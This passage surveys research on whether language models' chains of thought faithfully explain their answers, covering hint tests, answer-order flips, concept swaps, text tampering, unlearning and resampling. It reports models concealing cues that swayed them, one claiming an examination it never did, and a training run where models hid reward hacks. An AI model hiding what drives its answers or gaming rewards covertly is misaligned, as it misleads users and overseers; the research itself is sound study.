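In this test, the tester knows one real cause of the answer without looking inside the model, because nothing else in the question changed. But a model that is about equally likely to give either of two answers might switch after any small change to the prompt, so if each version is asked only once, some switches will have little to do with the professor. Asking each version many times reduces this problem.

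The test covers only the factor that the tester planted, so a chain that mentions the professor could still misdescribe everything else. The test also provides no information about questions where the cue didn't change the answer.

### From two models to twelve

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their cues included worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, and answers attributed to an authority. The cues changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the explanations didn't mention the cues.

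In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six types of cue on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Further training that rewarded correct answers increased these mentions only modestly before the gains leveled off. A model trained to exploit cues for reward mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

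Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The five cues made of added text switched the answer in 10,276 cases, which Young scored in two ways. In the stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on the cue to reach its answer. In the looser one, Young accepted any chain with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three models.

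| Planted cue | Mentioned, strict judge | Mentioned, looser check |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question lists this as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
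| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as a mention. The professor came up in nearly every chain, but the strict judge found the professor's opinion used as a reason for the answer in only about half of them. A chain passes the looser check but fails the strict one if it contains the opinion and a claim to set it aside, then ends in the same answer. The choice of check also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve on the looser check and seventh on the strict one.

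On the strict measure, models scored from 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found for it. Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A figure such as "25 percent" therefore depends on the cues and the judge as well as the model, and we can't carry it over to other situations. Whether a cue is helpful or harmful may matter too. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

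Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a one-letter reply has no room for reasons.

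### What models say when asked about the hint

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) added a follow-up question to the test. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered questions that contained a cue for a wrong answer, either a tag marking that answer as verified or a remark that a user who is usually correct believes it. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the cue in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 2 percent of its trials. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4 percent of the trials, they said they had noticed hints.

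Mehta's evidence only weakly supports the conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The 20.7 percent covers all trials, including those where the hint had no effect. In one example, a tag claimed that GDP stands for "General Development Plan", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and explained the term without mentioning the tag. This explanation left out nothing that had influenced the answer. The models' answers to the follow-up question are also weak evidence of what they noticed earlier. The original question was still part of their input, so they could find the hint when asked about hints, whether or not they had used it before.

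The relevant cases are the 1,281, across all of the main experiment's conditions, in which the model followed the hint. It mentioned the hint in 899 of them. Mehta sorts the other 382 into 317 in which the model denied the hint when asked and 65 in which it admitted it. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.4 percent, unless "denied" means that the model admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had any influence. If so, asking models about the hint mostly failed to get them to say that it had influenced their answers.

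Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they mentioned hints, but when told to look for hints and report them, they mentioned every hint in the main experiment and 85 to 90 percent in a later one. In a further experiment, however, this instruction reduced accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 percent and raised the share of hints that the models followed from 29.5 to 53.2 percent. The models also appeared to report hints in 68.2 percent of questions that had none, but this figure may be too high because Mehta searched for words like "hint" and "notice", which would also count statements such as "I notice no hints".

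### Is an omission the same as a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava reply that a short explanation may leave out the hint, which would make the explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested three small models on OpenBookQA and two other sets of questions. When the models switched their answers, their explanations failed to mention the hint at least 80 percent of the time. Yet many of these explanations passed two other tests, which check whether the answer depends on the written steps.

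If the cue has merely dropped out, they reason, it should turn up when the model explains itself repeatedly. They had each model answer every question 128 times. Suppose that n of these attempts switched to the hinted answer and that c of those mentioned the cue. The probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, include at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They average this over all questions. For example, if 100 attempts switched to the spoon and 10 of them mentioned the professor, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84.

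For the professor cue, faithful@16 came close to 0.9 for Google's Gemma model and stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the answer was hidden in a metadata tag or marked with black squares, the three models' scores hardly changed as k grew. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a tag or a mark, as worth acknowledging. They read the rising curve as a sign of incompleteness and the flat ones as real unfaithfulness.

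Faithful@k doesn't support that conclusion, because by construction it never falls as k grows, and it rises for any model that sometimes mentions the cue. If a model mentioned the professor in 13 percent of its attempts at every question, it would score about 0.9 at k = 16. If it mentioned the tag in 0.5 percent, it would score 0.08. The curves could therefore differ only because the model mentions the cues at different rates, which the ordinary hint test already measures. Someone who reads just one explanation would have a 13 percent chance of seeing the professor mentioned, even though the score at k = 16 is about 0.9.

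Zaman and Srivastava also attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight length limits, but sampling more chains doesn't make any of them longer. An explanation with room for a paragraph about wood and moisture also has room for the phrase "the professor thinks so".

The model that checked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. It agreed with human annotators 80 percent of the time. If all three figures come from the same sample, it falsely reported a mention in about one in ten of the chains that had none. False reports at that rate, spread at random, would push faithful@16 above 0.8 on their own. The flat curves for the other two cues show that the errors were not spread that evenly, but the exact heights of the curves mean little.

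### How an unmentioned hint acts through the written steps

Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence in their *mediation analysis*, which separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. It can act directly, whatever the chain of thought contains, or it can change the chain, which then changes the answer. To tell these apart, they combined questions and chains that didn't belong together. Let x be the original question and c the chain the model wrote for it, and let xₕ and cₕ be the question with the hint and the chain written for that. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average

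direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model a question without the professor, followed by a chain that it wrote with him in the question but that doesn't mention him. These chains raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata tag, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. But for Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, chains written with the tag made the hinted answer less likely.

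Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied where in the chain this influence appears. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model a set of MMLU questions, running each question 100 times with a professor's opinion and 100 times without it. They found 40 questions on which the opinion made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each one, they picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then placed the chain's first sentence after the question without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

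The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, not because of any single sentence. With the hint removed, the model didn't spot an obvious mistake and turn back. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly changes which fact the model recalls next or how it presents the evidence, and these small changes add up. The hint also affects whether the model reconsiders, since the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often with a hint.

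They found a similar pattern with an ordinary source of bias. A model with 8 billion parameters decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Each résumé stayed the same while the name varied to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Chains in such tasks almost never mention race or gender. Even so, the kinds of sentences in the chain accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women tended slightly to favor an interview.

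These experiments show that in many cases the written argument helped to produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterward, even though it left out the hint. But the argument may still not be an accurate account of why the model gave that answer. A chain that ends with "so the answer is the wooden spoon" will push the model toward that answer, whatever led the model to write it. Even an argument that the model made up to agree with the professor can influence its answer.

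So Zaman and Srivastava's reply rebuts the label "unfaithful" but does little to defend the explanation. If the model reasoned from moisture to conduction to the spoon, the steps it gives are faithful, but the explanation is incomplete because it omits the professor, without whom the model would have picked the armor. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer most needs to know about the professor.

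### Asking the question the other way round

Real questions seldom include a cue such as a professor's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that needs no planted cue. A model answers whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. If it answers yes to both or no to both, at least one of its explanations is flawed.

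One pair of questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of those answers, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the model didn't mention in either one that the order of the names affected its answer.

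Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs about topics like locations and release dates, and put each question ten times to 15 leading models and one model without further training. They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 points on that whole type of question, and this lean pointed to the wrong answer on the version it got wrong. These conditions filter out most cases of plain ignorance, which would produce errors in both directions.

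GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.5 percent. Reasoning models had much lower rates: 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lowest rate makes that version look better than it is, because it gave no definite answer at least once on 27 percent of the questions. A version allowed to reason for longer did this less often and had slightly more flagged pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues also estimate that about 2 percent of their data remains ambiguous, so rates far below that may be partly due to ambiguous questions.

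The wording of a question could affect which facts the model recalls, and its answer could then really depend on a wrong date, as its explanation says. A flagged pair therefore doesn't prove that the model chose "no" first and found reasons afterward. In the median model, 52 percent of the flagged pairs fit this account, with inconsistent facts but the same style of argument. Another 18 percent had the same facts in both versions but a different argument. Differences in recall can't explain these pairs, so they are the best evidence that a bias toward one answer shaped the explanation.

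The same paper describes chains in which a model claims to have done work that the chain doesn't contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, was asked to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for n = 2 or above, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. The chain contains no such examination. When the researchers showed this step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than non-reasoning models from the same three developers.

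### Changing one detail of the question

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) start from details already in a question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 was given two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

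To measure this, they use a language model to list the separate details, or *concepts*, in a question and to write versions with one concept changed or removed. They then calculate two numbers for each concept. The causal effect is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts, on average, when that concept changes. They measure the shift with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in the question, so it is high if the explanations more often cite the concepts that have larger effects on the answer.

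One question, from a task that Turpin and colleagues designed to bring out social bias, describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, or that this is undetermined. These were the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
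|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were open to interpretation. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the model often named the man who had asked for help, even though the actions were just as ambiguous as before. Matton and colleagues think safety training made the model avoid a judgment about a poor man and a rich one, and the explanation doesn't mention this.

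The need to be brief is a weaker defense here, because GPT-4o both omitted the wealth and gave a reason that had almost no effect on its answer. Giving that reason misrepresented the model's process. However, changing a single concept can miss a real cause. If either of two details is enough for an answer, removing one changes nothing, even if the model used both.

The overall scores on this task were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On questions from medical licensing exams, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. Each figure is based on only 30 questions, and the margins of error overlap too much to rank the models. A model can also score well despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question because it did rely on what the men were doing, but it almost never mentioned their wealth, which also affected its answer.

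The medical examples show why the details matter more than the score. One patient was a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, but its explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect, so a doctor checking the explanation would have focused on the wrong information.

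### When training puts pressure on the reasoning text

Training can also remove disclosures that a model used to make. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model was using *reward hacks*, shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task properly.

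During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26 percent, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before.

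This is a single small run, but it bears on the argument about incompleteness. At the start of the run, the model had enough room to mention most of its shortcuts, so the short length of the explanations can't account for its later omissions. The comparison run suggests that the training pressure caused them.

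## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. If a model still answers that armor conducts electricity after someone deletes the step about metal, the step apparently didn't matter. Unlike hint tests, in which researchers add a cue to the question and then examine the explanation, these tests work on ordinary questions.

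### Four ways to tamper with the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed four changes to a chain of thought. They use these to check for three ways in which the chain could misrepresent how the model got its answer. Cutting the chain short and inserting a mistake both test whether the answer was already settled before the model wrote its reasons. Rewording tests for information hidden in the phrasing, and filler tests for computation that the chain doesn't reveal. For the armor question, the four changes would work like this:

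- Cutting the chain short: keep only "a suit of armor is made of metal", or nothing at all, and ask for the answer. If the model still answers yes, it didn't need the rest of the chain.
- Inserting a mistake: change the step to "a suit of armor is made of glass" and let the model continue from there. If it still answers yes, it is probably ignoring what it wrote.
- Rewording: have another model paraphrase the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, then let the first model finish. If accuracy drops, the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.
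- Filler: replace the whole chain with a row of dots. If the dots help as much as the chain did, the benefit came from the extra computation that a longer text allows, and the steps may have little to do with it.

Lanham and colleagues tried these changes on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. Rewording the chains barely changed accuracy, and the dots did not improve it. In this model, the benefit of a chain came neither from a hidden code nor from extra computation alone.

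The effects of cutting the written steps and of inserting mistakes into them varied widely between sets of questions. The last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers intervened. A score of 0 means no answer changed.

| Questions | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
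| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing out the steps changed the model's answer on more than 60 percent of the algebra problems but fewer than 10 percent of the science questions. The armor question comes from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, so this model would probably have given the same answer without the steps.

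A chain can also affect answers without improving them. On the logic questions, the chains raised accuracy by only one point, although cutting the chain often changed the answer. The chains must have made almost as many correct answers wrong as they corrected.

One algebra problem shows how strongly a model can follow its own text. In an invented population, 30 percent own a TV, and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 percent. When a mistake planted in its written steps changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67 percent. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as the closest option, but 7.2 is slightly closer to 6.) The question still gave the correct 24 percent, so the model could have recovered from the mistake.

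Larger models depended on their chains less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after writing a chain than one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, dependence fell as the models grew and as the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model depends little on its chain if it can already predict the answer confidently. The percentages come from 2023 models that wrote a few sentences at a time, so we shouldn't apply them to current models, which can write hundreds of steps.

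The test with dots also shows only that the model Lanham and colleagues used gained nothing from the extra computation, and other models may benefit. Pan and colleagues describe later experiments in which models solved complex reasoning tasks while writing only dots, and others in which models did better after learning to use a special "pause" token. Lanham and colleagues' model had probably never seen input like the dots, and they give this as a reason why its accuracy fell slightly on some questions.

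### Removing the fact instead of the sentence

Even if "a suit of armor is made of metal" is deleted from a chain, the model can still recall the fact and reach the same answer for the same reason. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two properties. *Contextual faithfulness* means that the answer depends on the written chain. *Parametric faithfulness* means that the chain matches what the model uses from its *parameters*, the numbers set during training that store its knowledge.

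To test parametric faithfulness, they make the model "unlearn" one step at a time:

1. The model answers a question directly and then with a chain of thought. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. They split the chain into sentences.
3. For one sentence, they train a copy of the model to make its content words less probable. They also train the copy to keep its output on sentences from other chains close to the original model's.
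4. They ask the copy the question again, without a chain of thought.
5. They repeat this with a fresh copy for each sentence. If any copy changes its answer, they count the chain as faithful.

They also score each step more finely by measuring how much the probability of the original answer falls when the model unlearns that step.

The experiments covered four small models and four sets of questions, including OpenBookQA. Unlearning a step changed the answer for 22 to 71 percent of the chains, depending on the model and the questions, while inserting a mistake into the text changed it for 16 to 65 percent. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On OpenBookQA, for example, it changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 44 percent of the chains, compared with 18 percent for inserted mistakes. So a model can ignore a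 mistake inserted into a sentence of its chain and still rely on the fact that the sentence originally stated.

A copy might also change its answer because the extra training damaged it. Tutek and colleagues found that the copies' scores on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points, and that the copies kept the same answers to about 95 to 99.5 percent of other questions from the same set. But a chain passes if any one of its copies changes its answer, so the chance of an accidental pass grows with the number of copies. For the smaller Llama model on OpenBookQA, 3.9 percent of the answers to other questions changed. At that rate, a chain of five steps would pass by accident about 18 percent of the time. The actual rate was 69 percent, so damage probably explains only a minority of the changes.

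An explanation may be faithful even if no answer changes, because the training may have failed to remove the fact or the model may have had a second good reason for its answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore call their rate a lower bound, although that also assumes that every change came from removing the fact and not from damage to the model.

People also rated how well individual steps supported the answer. On a sample of 100, their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how far the answer's probability fell after the model unlearned the step. Readers therefore can't rely on their own sense of which step is important.

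The method leaves out every question on which the chain changed the model's answer, which are the ones where the model most needed its chain. Changing the text shows whether the model uses what it wrote to reach its answer, while unlearning shows whether the chain contains knowledge that the model would also use if it wrote nothing. For an easy question like the one about armor, the answer may depend heavily on the stored fact and hardly at all on the written sentence that states it.

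### Finding the steps that matter by resampling

Changing a chain can produce text the model would never have written, and unlearning changes the model itself. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by stopping a chain after each step, letting the same model finish it 50 times, and counting how often the model reaches the original answer.

Let s be the question plus everything the model has written so far. The *value* V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, will reach the same final answer as in the original chain. If a is the next step, Q(s, a) is that probability after the step has been added. The *advantage* of the step is the difference:

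A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A step with a positive advantage makes the original answer more likely, and one with a negative advantage makes it less likely.

In the main example, a model solves a geometry problem from a mathematics competition. At step 220, it considers whether it made an error in setting up the problem, and at step 305, whether the error is in the coordinates of point A. The remark at step 220 left the probability of the final answer unchanged, so its advantage was 0. The remark at step 305 uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent, an advantage of 0.42. The second remark is more specific, but a reader could hardly guess how much more it mattered.

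Few steps matter this much. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95 percent sure that it changed the value by more than 0.1. Only 1.8 percent of steps met this standard in math solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The share was even lower in *thinking mode*, in which the model writes a much longer chain.

These figures are probably too low, because the method misses about half of all jumps of 0.15 and a quarter of jumps of 0.2. It also discards jumps that it can't attribute to a single step. It would miss most of the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found, in which a hint acts through many small changes. But even if there were a few times as many consequential steps, a large majority of steps would still have changed little individually.

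As in the 2023 experiments, difficulty mattered. Solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while solutions to easier problems did so less often. Adding a cue for one of the answers also made consequential steps less common. When Qwen3-1.7B judged moral dilemmas, 58 percent of its responses contained a consequential step without the cue, and 15 percent did with it.

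Du and colleagues also measured the value for the correct answer instead of the original one. Without thinking mode, the correct answer was more likely than not from the first step onward in 24 percent of responses. With thinking mode, the figure was 61 percent, but the researchers had left out the longest chains, which may well have been for the hardest problems. They conclude that problems where the correct answer is more likely than not from the first step onward are "effectively solved before the response begins".

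That conclusion doesn't follow, because the value at the first step is the chance of success *if the model writes the rest of its chain*. Someone who can reliably do long division on paper has a high chance of success before writing the first digit, but doesn't yet know the answer. To find out whether the model already knows the answer, the researchers would have to make it answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues did.

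Their other main finding is that the text gives little indication of which steps matter. They asked several language models to judge each step's importance from the text, and the best scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. They then trained models specifically for this task. In responses with a correct answer, only 8 to 16 percent of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5 percent were consequential. Ranking the steps using a second set of resampled continuations would have achieved about 72 percent.

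The trained models did much better on responses with a wrong answer, where 55 to 60 percent of their top choices were consequential. That may be because many wrong answers appear suddenly in the step that states them, which is easy to spot. Du and colleagues used small models and mostly math problems, so readers might do better with other models or tasks. But reading a correct solution is not a reliable way to find where it was decided.

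### Is there a point after which the steps stop mattering?

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain, after which corrupting a step has little effect or even helps the model. This would fit the earlier evidence from activations that models settle on an answer partway through.

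They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and measure how far the model's *margin* falls. The margin is the score the model gives the correct answer minus the score of the strongest alternative. The effect of the corruption, as a percentage, is

NLDD = 100 × (margin with the original chain − margin with the corrupted chain) / |margin with the original chain|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, meaning the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer. The horizon is the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step.

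The evidence for a common horizon is weak. Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: matching brackets, reasoning about made-up categories and school math. This gave nine horizons.

| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Made-up categories | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

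Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70 and 85 percent of the way through the chain. On the made-up categories, two of the models have their horizon at the last step, so no steps come after it. Because the horizon is defined as a maximum, the method will find one in any chain, whether or not anything changes there.

The design also makes a weak effect late in the chain hard to interpret. If someone corrupts step 7 of 8, the first six steps are intact and may already be enough for the answer, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The model could have used step 7 when it first wrote the chain, even if it can answer without it.

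Their most striking result doesn't depend on the horizon. Gemma got 99 percent of the questions about made-up categories right, but its average NLDD was −52.5, which means it was more confident in the correct answer when its chain was corrupted and cut. Llama and DeepSeek got all of these questions right and had positive scores of 20.6 and 84.3. The three models therefore used their chains very differently, even though their accuracy was nearly identical.

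### Why dependence doesn't establish faithfulness

Even if a test finds that an answer depends on a step, the step may not describe how the model reached that answer. It may have stated an answer for the model to copy, as in the chain about the wooden spoon. It may also have helped by letting the model do more computation before answering, as the experiments with dots suggest.

Inserting a mistake can also change an answer that didn't depend on the original step. Suppose a model remembers the answer to the armor question from its training text and writes the step about metal only because explanations usually contain one. A researcher changes "metal" to "glass", and the model now answers no. This shows that the false statement affected the answer, but not that the true statement had affected it before. Tutek and colleagues warn that a mistake may lead the model to follow the altered text instead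 of its original reasoning.

An answer can also depend only partly on the written steps. Pan and colleagues describe research in which a model worked toward an answer directly from the question while also following the steps, and the two computations merged in its later layers. Removing the steps may then lower the model's confidence without changing its answer, so a test that checks only whether the answer changes would show no dependence.

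Written steps may still be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on them. Someone who adds up a bill in their head and then writes out the sum gives a true account of the calculation, even though the answer doesn't depend on the writing. Lanham and colleagues agree that reasoning produced after the answer is settled can be faithful, and say that reasoning which does affect the answer can be unfaithful. They treat dependence as evidence of faithfulness because it rules out some ways the reasoning could be misleading.

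Resampling has a similar problem, because advantage only measures what a step adds to what we could already expect from the model. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical formula correctly from any point in the chain. It may have to work out a certain part of the formula to do so, but if it does that in every continuation, the step that works it out has an advantage of 0. In the same way, "a suit of armor is made of metal" could be essential to the argument and still have no advantage, because the model would have written it anyway.

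### Do the tests measure faithfulness at all?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise the more basic objection that the usual tests measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness. Changing a model's input and comparing its outputs can show whether its answers and explanations fit together, but not whether an explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model could use entirely separate parameters for answers and explanations and still keep the two consistent.

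They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For the tests described here, even "necessary" is too strong, because a true report of a redundant step can fail them. Unlearning partly avoids the objection because it intervenes on the parameters. But the result is still judged by the model's output, so it shows only that the answer and the step share some stored knowledge.

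Parcalabescu and Frank were also the first to run eight existing tests on the same 11 models. When Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 1 percent of its explanations passed a hint test, 47 percent passed a rewording test, 53 percent passed a cutting test and 58 percent passed a test with inserted mistakes. Another test adds a word to the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it, and 65 percent passed.

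Some of this spread is expected, because mentioning a hint is different from depending on a step. The results for GPT-2, an early and much weaker model, are harder to justify. It passed the cutting, mistakes and filler tests 0 percent of the time and the rewording test 100 percent of the time, because it kept its answer whatever happened to the text. An unchanged answer counts as a sign of faithfulness in the rewording test but as a sign of unfaithfulness in the other three.

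The results also varied considerably when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests, because the models wrote different explanations each time. They propose a steadier measure, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. If "armor" matters most for the answer and "conduct" for the explanation, the score is low. They note that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency.

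Unlearning doesn't settle the disagreement. When Zaman and Srivastava applied it to reasoning chains that didn't mention a hint, two Llama models generally did better on unlearning than on the filler test, but a Gemma model did better on the filler test, so the choice of test could change how a researcher ranks these models.

To find out which tests are right, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, try to create them by editing the facts a model has learned. One edited version treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. When asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no, but for different reasons. For the Berlin version, "Berlin is the capital of France" is the faithful explanation and "London is the capital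 of France" is the unfaithful one. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. A test's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it does so, and guessing would give 0.5.

They tried seven kinds of test on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. None beat guessing in every case. These are the results of the four text interventions on two of the tasks:

| Test | Checking facts, Qwen | Checking facts, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
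|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Rewording | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

On fact-checking, the filler test was the best for Qwen but the worst for Gemma, where it usually scored the unfaithful explanation higher. The rewording test was the most reliable, but it did significantly better than guessing in only five of the eight combinations of model and task, and never by much. On questions that needed several reasoning steps, where a chain of thought matters most, no test did significantly better than guessing. Using larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the results.

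The benchmark has its own weaknesses. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by adding the new fact to the prompt, and they wrote most of the explanations themselves instead of taking them from the models. They checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did on a fact-checking task, but did so less than half the time on an analogy task, so the results for the analogy task mean little.

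They also report extremely low scores for yes-or-no versions of the tests, such as 0.008 for the filler test on checking facts. Their formula gives a test 0 whenever it returns the same verdict for both explanations. A score far below guessing therefore shows that the test could almost never distinguish the two explanations, not that it rated the wrong one higher.

Even the finer scores may do badly because a wrong explanation can support the answer as well as the right one. "London is the capital of France" is the wrong explanation for the Berlin version of the model, but once it is in the input, it is just as good a reason to answer no. Replacing either explanation with dots removes a reason for that answer, so the filler test can detect that the model was using the text, but not whether the text states what the edited model believes.

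## What does looking inside the model add?

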